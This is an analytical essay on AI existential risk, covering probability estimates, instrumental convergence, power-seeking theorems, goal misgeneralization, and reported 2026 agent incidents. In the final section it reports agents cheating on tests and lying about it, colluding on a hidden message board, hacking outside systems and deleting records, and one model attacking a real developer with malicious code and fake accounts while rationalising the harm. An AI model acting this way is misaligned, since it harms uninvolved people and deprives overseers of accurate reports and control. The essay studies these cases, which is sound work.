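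Humanity might instead ban the research, an outcome Cappelen and colleagues call a cultural plateau. A ban would have to hold everywhere, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. They think a frightening accident is one of the more plausible ways a ban could come about, as the Hindenburg disaster helped to end the airship. Safety work that prevents a moderate accident may therefore also prevent the ban that would have followed, leaving people to face a more powerful system later. They propose being ready to use an accident to bring about a ban, but not causing one.

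If AI does become extremely powerful, humanity could survive through alignment, which here means that the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy people. The systems would not have to be kind, since one that pursued only obscure mathematics might leave everyone alone. But a system that ignored people would be useless to the company that built it, so the company would build another.

The remaining possibility is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that plans to destroy them. Cappelen and colleagues rely on small risks adding up over the few thousand years they consider. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one such failure in 3,000 years would be 95%. The conclusion holds only if the yearly risk never falls close to zero. If people found a lasting solution after a century, the total risk would be under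 10%.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the chance of destruction is again the product of their chances of failing. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. The paper mistakenly describes the last two as a 6,561-fold disagreement about survival, but that ratio applies to destruction. The pessimist gives humanity a 34% chance of surviving and the optimist 99.99%, about a threefold difference, so the size of the disagreement depends on which outcome is compared.

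The paper's simpler calculation is more persuasive. Someone who is 80% sure that AI will never become extremely powerful must still be at least 75% sure that humanity would survive if it did, to keep their estimate of destruction at 5% or lower. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that 5% is a reasonable minimum. The similarity to the 2021 figure means little, because that figure covered the years to 2070 and theirs covers millennia.

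### Conflict without destruction

*Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025), a published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, disputes the claim that powerful AI systems would probably come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that companies will train AI workers to serve some people's interests against others', and that AI systems will compete with humanity for scarce resources. Svarc points out that countries also pursue long-term goals, favor their own citizens and come into conflict with foreigners, yet nobody would infer from this alone that a sufficiently powerful country would destroy humanity. He says a good argument would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the state of mind of the people who control them. He adds that wanting some power, as a parent who earns a living does, is different from wanting ever more of it at any cost.

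Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in strength. Humanity might have no way to threaten a vastly more powerful machine. They also said that countries do pose a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years. On alignment, they said they had claimed only that nobody should be nearly certain it will succeed, not that it was very unlikely to.

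The point about deterrence is a good one, but a lack of deterrence only removes a reason for restraint. France could overrun Monaco without fearing its army, and has no wish to. Stronger peoples have also destroyed weaker ones many times in history, so the comparison with countries can't settle the matter either way. Svarc is right that the two-premise argument skips the hardest part, which is the series of steps from powerful AI to the destruction of humanity. The longer argument is more useful here because it lays out those steps, so a reader can dispute each one.

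### Which kinds of disempowerment would be catastrophic

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) observes that people have discussed whether AI systems could seize power far more than whether humanity would lose power as a result. He distinguishes three kinds of loss.

- Domination: AI systems use illegitimate power over people to make them do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach also has power over the players, but they consent to it and it benefits them.
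- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, which includes getting food and shelter and forming relationships.
- Disenfranchisement: people lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

Bales mostly sets aside how bad these outcomes would be, but the catastrophe premise depends on it. Incapacitation is the clearest case, because few people would hesitate to call it an existential catastrophe if nearly everyone permanently lost the ability to live a decent life. Domination varies more in severity. Dictators already dominate millions of people, and countries have recovered from dictatorship, so domination by machines would be an existential catastrophe only if it covered nearly everyone and nobody could end it.

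Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. People might live in comfort and choose their own jobs and friends while machines made every decision about civilization's direction. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as survival, because their definition of destruction excludes political control by AI if people keep enough freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith's figures imply that the same future would very probably be a catastrophe.

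If machines permanently took power from people but kept them comfortable, there would be a strong case for calling it a catastrophe. The comfort would last only as long as the machines kept providing it. Bales also notes that disenfranchisement removes a safeguard against extinction, because many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity survives. Knowingly choosing to share power with AI systems would be different. Carlsmith leaves open that this may eventually be right, and his argument concerns only power that people lose against their will.

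Another critic, Kate Vredenburgh, pointed to a future in which people survive indefinitely at a miserable standard of living. Cappelen and colleagues concede that their definition leaves this out. They doubt it is likely, because AI systems that took resources from people until people were barely subsisting would have little reason to stop there.

Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. The multiplication works only if "disempowerment" means the same thing in the last two premises. Evidence that AI systems will push people around in some areas of life supports only a mild form of disempowerment, while the 95% applies to the total and permanent form.

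### When multiplying misleads

Carlsmith himself pointed out that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several premises can go wrong, for example when people don't properly imagine that the earlier premises are true. Someone who thinks today that AI has a 3% chance of disempowering humanity might assign 3% to the disempowerment premise. But that premise assumes a world in which power-seeking machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and in that world the same person would surely be more worried.

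The number of premises can also distort the estimate. A cautious person who never gives a premise more than 90% cannot get more than 53% from six premises, or more than 12% from twenty. As a check, Carlsmith recast his argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. The number of survival stories can distort an estimate in the same way. An optimist who lists ten of them and gives each an even chance puts the chance of destruction below one in a thousand.

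Multiplying the probabilities of the premises also covers only one route to catastrophe. Humanity could lose control even if the incentives premise were false, for example if somebody released a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. Three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of catastrophe, would give a total chance of about 14%. Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound for this reason, though he guessed that other kinds of power-seeking would add only a percentage point or two.

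*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes the deeper objection that the question should have been how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that asking how to avoid a catastrophe may bias people towards low estimates. Suppose safety requires four things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. Multiplying gives a 41% chance of safety and a 59% chance of trouble, even though each step was likely to go right. Whether to multiply the steps to disaster or the steps to safety depends on what happens if nobody does anything special, which can't be worked out by arithmetic.

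People who dislike multiplying probabilities sometimes tell a single story instead. For example, an AI system copies itself onto rented servers, pays a laboratory to make a virus and releases it. This story may feel more likely than the bare claim that AI will kill people, because it is easier to picture, but each added detail can only make it less probable. The story still depends on every step happening, even if no one puts numbers on them. Carlsmith was somewhat uneasy about his own scenario, which seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future of that type are generally wrong.

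In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) suggests combining the two methods. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises for disaster gives a lower bound on the risk, because it leaves out other routes to disaster, while multiplying the probabilities that each survival story fails gives an upper bound, because it leaves out other ways to survive. For example, humanity might survive in a world with many superhuman AI systems if the aligned ones restrain the rest. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add this as a fifth story, which at even odds would halve their 6.25% estimate.

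The bounds depend on the accuracy of the estimates used to calculate them. If someone puts 40% where the truth is 4%, their "lower bound" may be far too high. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that they have missed much. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, where an unlisted reason would be surprising. But people know those reasons from going to many parties, and nobody has lived through the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

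Finally, an average can hide how uncertain its factors are. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. For example, suppose a disaster requires two things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average chance of each is 50%, so the average risk is 25%. But the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so it is below 10% in three cases out of four. That is reassuring about which case we are probably in, but decisions about how much to spend on prevention should use the 25%, because the 81% case contains most of the expected harm.

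## Why a capable machine might seek power

Carlsmith's estimate assumes that some AI systems will seek power, though hardly anyone would deliberately build one to do so. Steven Pinker suspects that people who expect this are picturing a machine with human ambitions. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his view, human intelligence comes with rivalry and a taste for dominance because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive, and a machine that people design needn't have those traits.

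### Goals and the means to them

The people Pinker is arguing with mostly agree that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. On this view, intelligence doesn't bring kindness either, and a superintelligence might care only about counting grains of sand or, in Bostrom's best-known example, making as many paperclips as possible.

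Bostrom expected trouble from the means such a machine would use. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different agents will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as survival and resources, because these serve so many goals. A machine that makes paperclips and a machine that looks for a cure for cancer would both do better with more money and computing power. Neither could continue its work if someone switched it off, or, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A paperclip maker would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since it would probably make fewer paperclips afterward.

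Omohundro (2008) had made much the same argument four years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives*. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, "unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that a harmless goal is not enough to make a machine harmless and that designers would have to do something more, but he did not show that they would fail.

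The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it can sound. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend it as a claim about what is possible, then use it as a claim about what is likely. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not automatically be good, but how likely the machine is to have a bad goal depends on how people build it.

### Whether a clever machine would rethink its goals

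Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. General intelligence is the whole range of human mental abilities, including the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding the means to a given goal. They say that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence and don't together support the conclusion.

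Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect such a program to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But these people never suppose it might also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary, because a program that can consider robbing a bank should also be able to consider whether robbery is wrong.

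Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the Go program could consider changing its goal and would then carry on as before. A machine would judge a new goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would usually go on making paperclips. If someone tells the Go program that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments, it can accept that this is true and still have no reason to act differently.

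He allows for odd exceptions. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximizer adopts a new goal, and promises to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The maximizer should accept, because giving up its goal would yield the most paperclips.

Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that rejecting the orthogonality thesis requires holding that moral knowledge restricts which final goals a system can have. Häggström breaks this into three claims: there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent would be able to discover them, and knowing them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they are all true but doesn't rule it out. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* takes the possibility more seriously, arguing that a mind millions of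 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. It puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50%.

Even if a superintelligence found the moral truth and acted on it, people might not survive. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on this would have a strong reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

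Häggström's reply works best for a machine with one clear goal. People have many vague, often conflicting goals, and they sometimes change them on reflection. Häggström attributes this to human confusion. But the leading AI systems of 2026 learned largely from human writing, and they may resemble a confused person more than a paperclip maximizer. Reflection might then change their goals too, for better or worse. This gives Müller and Cannon a reason to doubt that a machine's goals would stay fixed, but not to expect that they would improve.

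### Counting outcomes

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues tried to give a mathematical proof where Bostrom and Omohundro had argued in words. A small example illustrates most of the idea.

Suppose a household robot has two buttons. Stop shuts it down permanently, and Continue lets it choose to end up in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. Nobody knows the robot's goals, so we assign each of the four outcomes a random value, without favoring any of them. Ignoring ties, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and Continue leads to three of them. The probability that the robot should press Continue is therefore 3/4, even if it has no fear of death. With 99 places to choose from, the probability would be 99/100, and with *n* places it would be n/(n + 1).

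Now suppose that one door leads to the kitchen or the garden, and the other leads to the garage or the attic. The best outcome is equally likely to be behind either door, so the same reasoning gives each door a 50% chance, and we can't predict which one the robot will choose without knowing what it wants.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalized the first of these cases. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function lists the rewards, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. They define the power of an agent in state *s* as:

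POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in *s*, because the agent did nothing to get it. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well whatever your goals turn out to be. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the robot cares about the long run, its power is 1/2 once it has shut down and 3/4 while it can still choose among three rooms, because the best of three such numbers averages 3/4.

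An average depends on which reward functions are likely, so Turner and colleagues also defined "most goals" in a way that does not depend on this. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the outcomes. For example, a robot that values shutdown at 3 and the rooms at 2, 1 and 0 will press Stop. But there are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and 18 of them put the 3 on a room. They proved that, under certain conditions, if one choice offers a copy of everything another choice offers, at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favor the choice with more options as favor the other.

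Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game goes to a single "game over" screen and stays there. A player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including ones that have nothing to do with the score. They conclude that an agent that maximizes its average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it, if it could. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

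This is not true by definition, because moving toward power can lead away from a goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence (2022)*, Turner's thesis, describes a small environment where one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is better two times in three. Similarly, an airport gives a traveler access to more places than a bus stop does, but going there wastes time if most of the likely destinations are on the bus route.

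### From the theorems to real machines

The theorems assume that the agent can see everything relevant about its environment and always makes the best possible choice. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman systems rarely act optimally, and that designers try to choose good reward functions instead of random ones. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption that the agent always chooses optimally. They considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn from experience, and found the same tendency to seek power wherever changing a system's settings could easily redirect it from one outcome to another.

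Turner himself later lost faith in the earlier result. In May 2023, he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal explanation of the result, calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He still thought the mathematics was correct, but objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of reward. During training, a program uses reward as a signal to adjust the system, and a system rewarded for something need not end up wanting the reward or anything the reward function describes.

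Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the robot's Stop option led to 300 different dreams and Continue still led to three rooms, counting outcomes would give a 99% chance that the robot should press Stop. Either that is right, and designers have an easy way to make machines retire, or it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much the same, and counting outcomes is a poor guide to what agents will do.

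I find it hard to see how the theorems alone could escape this.

A defender's best answer is that a paperclip maximizer cares about paperclips in the outside world, so it would place the same very low value on every dream. But this requires knowing something about the machine's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require that.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled values reveal much about a particular agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his values were shuffled, he might prefer robbery, and if the possible outcomes also included blackmail and murder, most shuffles would favor a crime. That doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not set his values at random, and training doesn't set a machine's goals at random either. The theorems describe what to expect from a machine whose goals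 could be anything, so their relevance depends on how much developers can control its goals.

### Wanting money and robbing a bank

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one. Thorstad separates them:

- Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
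- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Goal realization, the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals, therefore does not show that the agent will pursue it by every available means. Goal pursuit does not establish catastrophic goal pursuit either. Most people want to be paid, but few would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the existing arguments support the weaker claims and leave catastrophic goal pursuit unproven. Turner's theorems, for example, are about avoiding shutdown, so they help explain why a machine already bent on taking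 over would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to take over.

The bank example is persuasive because Thorstad has scruples. A machine that cared only about money would rob the bank if it expected to get away with it, so the question becomes whether machines will have scruples and how strong those scruples will be. His catastrophic claim may also be stronger than the case for danger requires, since it concerns a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. If companies run millions of agents, even a rare power-seeking kind could do great harm, though the others might help restrain it.

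The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that agents with unknown desires would lean towards keeping their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close options, since it would leave a machine with fewer agents to interact with. Wanting to keep an option is also different from wanting to make it as secure as possible. Someone who likes having a library nearby, for example, doesn't usually post guards around it. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that machines will seek power in a troubling way without assuming something more specific about what they want.

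Nathaniel Sharadin, another philosopher, argues that the standard philosophical accounts of what it means for resources to "promote" a goal don't support the frightening conclusion. On one account, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, but that leaves open what to compare the action with. For example, seizing a thousand servers makes finding a mathematical proof more likely than having no servers does, but perhaps no more likely than asking a university for computer time does.

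### When power is worth the risk

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the idea that they will. He imagines an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome, and always picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

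Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. He assumes that no outcome gets special treatment, that every pattern of utilities is possible, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. He then compares two positions under four definitions of "more power".

| The more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
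| All the other position's lotteries, and others too | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| All the other position's lotteries, with room to improve on each in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| A copy of the other's lotteries with the outcomes relabeled, and others too | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| A relabeled copy, with room to improve on each in every direction | Is more likely than not to choose it |

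Survival usually counts as power on the strictest of these definitions, because a dead agent gets only one lottery over outcomes, and a living agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also counts as power in at least a weak sense, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

Gallow warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything, it is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but still have consequences, such as that an agent that would do better with more power will accept a small enough risk to get it.

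However, real choices usually open some options and close others, so it may be impossible to rank them by power. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half and leaves the other three at a sixth each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates one is certain to get an outcome it likes with the veto, but gets one only five times in six with the boost. An agent that likes just one outcome gets it a third of the time with the veto and half the time with the boost. So which is worth more depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose.

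The prediction that a capable agent will seek power is more reliable when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly any agent could do better than that, whatever it wants. But the agent still has to weigh the risk of failure. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt 0, and living quietly among people 0.9. It should try to take over only if its chance of success is above 90%. If the quiet life is worth only 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough. A machine that finds life among people nearly as good as ruling them would therefore be much less dangerous than one that finds it almost worthless. A world with many strong competitors is also safer than one in which a single machine could take complete control.

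Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues said that they did not yet understand when seeking power leads to disempowering others. The question matters because a machine that gained power without taking any from people would not have taken over.

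### How training could produce unwanted goals

All of this leaves open what goals real machines will have. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it to do better on some measure, and hope it learns what they intended. This can go wrong in two well-known ways.

Developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent in a simple simulation for having as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible. The agent put a bucket over its head, so it couldn't see any dry plants, and stopped watering. Other researchers wanted a system to stack a red brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of one face of the red brick. It learned to turn the brick instead of stacking it. Both systems did what the reward encouraged, but the reward was a poor measure of what people wanted. Stuart Russell imagines a deadlier version, in which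 a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can test treatments on them.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward if the right and wrong goals lead to the same behavior during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. They trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. This made no difference until they put it in a place with plenty of keys, where it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as it could where trees were abundant, and destroyed the forest when it went somewhere new. Goal misgeneralization is harder to prevent than a bad reward, because checking the reward won't reveal it.

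Testing may not reveal that an AI system has goals its developers would object to. A system that had such goals and understood its situation would have a reason to hide them until it was in use. Researchers also still find it difficult to work out a large system's goals by examining its internal workings.

These examples show that training can produce unwanted goals, but the agents were very simple and their goals were modest. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about what happens to people, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything else. An agent's tendency to collect keys is weak evidence that a system would be misaligned to that degree.

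### Understanding what people want

Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong, mainly because language models understand what people mean, whereas the agent with the bucket had no idea what tomatoes were for. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys and ignoring chests. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had argued in 2023, for similar reasons, that agents built from language models are less dangerous.

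By 2026, people could give an AI system an instruction in ordinary language and usually expect it to infer what they left unsaid. This is a serious reply to the story of King Midas, whose wish was granted literally. In 2008, it was reasonable to fear that people would have to spell out everything they valued in exact instructions, and that a machine would follow any mistake to the letter.

But understanding a value is different from acting on it. A con artist who understands what his victims want is better at cheating them. Häggström's Go program could likewise explain the Ten Commandments flawlessly without following them. Müller and Cannon think the claim that a superintelligence could see what is right and have no motivation to do it needs an argument, and some philosophers hold that moral knowledge always brings some motivation. Even so, people often fail to do what they know they should,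 so a little motivation would not be enough.

A system that understands what people want can also understand what the people or programs grading its work will reward, which is not always the same thing. If it scores higher for appearing to finish a job than for admitting that it failed, training may push it to pretend, even though it still understands what honesty is.

Still, understanding probably makes the problem easier. Developers can reinforce a concept of human welfare that a model already has instead of building one from scratch, and a model that can recognize a harmful plan is at least able to reject it. Tarsney, who defends a limited form of instrumental convergence, thinks it is unclear whether removing unwanted tendencies from AI agents will be hard. GPT-4o's answers can't settle the question, because Thorstad asked what it would do in an imaginary situation and nothing depended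 on its reply. Better evidence comes from agents that had a real task and could finish it more easily by ignoring what people wanted.

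## What AI agents have done against their makers' wishes

In 2026 companies and outside testers recorded many cases in which AI agents disregarded people's wishes in order to finish a task. The cases bear on Carlsmith's premise that some AI systems will seek power in unintended ways, but most had little to do with power. An agent cheats when it takes credit for a task it hasn't properly done. It exceeds its permission when it tries to finish a task by doing something nobody allowed. It seeks power for its own sake when it goes after access, money or influence that the task doesn't require. This last behavior would be the most worrying, because an agent that only cheats or exceeds its permission has no obvious reason to continue once the task is finished.

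Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when the testers asked.

Cheating can also lead to worse things. That spring, a group of OpenAI's models that were supposed to be answering cybersecurity questions set up a secret message board and swapped notes on how to cheat. Staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By July the agents had reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Shepparton News reported that agents had also hacked parts of OpenAI's own systems, to cheat on tests or gain "greater freedom of movement", and that some had deleted or altered records of what they did. Freedom of movement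 would be useful to an agent seeking power, and also to one only trying to get the answers to a test.

### The attack on a software developer

The best-documented case of an agent exceeding its permission began as a routine UK AISI capture-the-flag test, in which a model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, its standard practice at the time, and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. On 28 July, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

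During the exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software developer who had no part in it. The model submitted malicious code to the developer's project, created several fake accounts to press for its approval, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise by several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

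During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident with a program that made up realistic responses, so the agent could not affect anything real.

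A model can keep only so much text in view, so during long tasks the system periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, and the agent continues from that. For the replays, the researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

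With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually told the researchers, when they questioned it separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

An explicit order usually stopped the agent but knowing that it would hurt someone did not, which is a problem because people can't list every harmful thing an agent must not do. AISI had given the models a list of off-limits targets, but had not told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack). According to Cyber Daily, AISI said afterward that until then "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary". The result also weakens the reassurance that Thorstad took from GPT-4o's sensible answers, since Mythos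 5 gave sensible answers about the developer too.

Five other models also often attacked in replays where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in any replay.

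Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that an AI was running the project, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake, although the date was correct.

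Every one of these bad arguments supported continuing the attack. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks and so favors those that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish, but they admit that their evidence for this cause is indirect, since they lacked details of the training. If they are right, misbehavior will be harder to catch by reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that in one of its own incidents its monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

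### OpenAI's published cases

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one case, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

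The delay may matter more than the breach itself, because Carlsmith's argument depends partly on whether people correct mistakes as fast as AI systems make them, and people can't correct mistakes they don't know about. OpenAI rated two of the cases it published that October "critical", and it took months to discover or disclose them.

Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) mentions an earlier case in which an agent removed the "obligation to be subservient". This sounds more like a bid for independence, but an agent might also do it because the obligation was getting in the way of a job.

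The published cases are not a reliable count of all incidents. OpenAI chose not to disclose one in which its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a database called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe ones.

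The largest search for such cases was somewhat reassuring. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems four times during tests, after someone mistakenly connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The scan doesn't show how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because in most of those transcripts it probably had no chance to attack anyone. The company's first, smaller search had also missed one of the four cases.

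### How much models differ

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the attack on the developer was a one-off. They ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why, in some cases, a model didn't try.

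| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
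| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mainly because it judged an attack to be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly met obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might get past those obstacles, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did attack more often.

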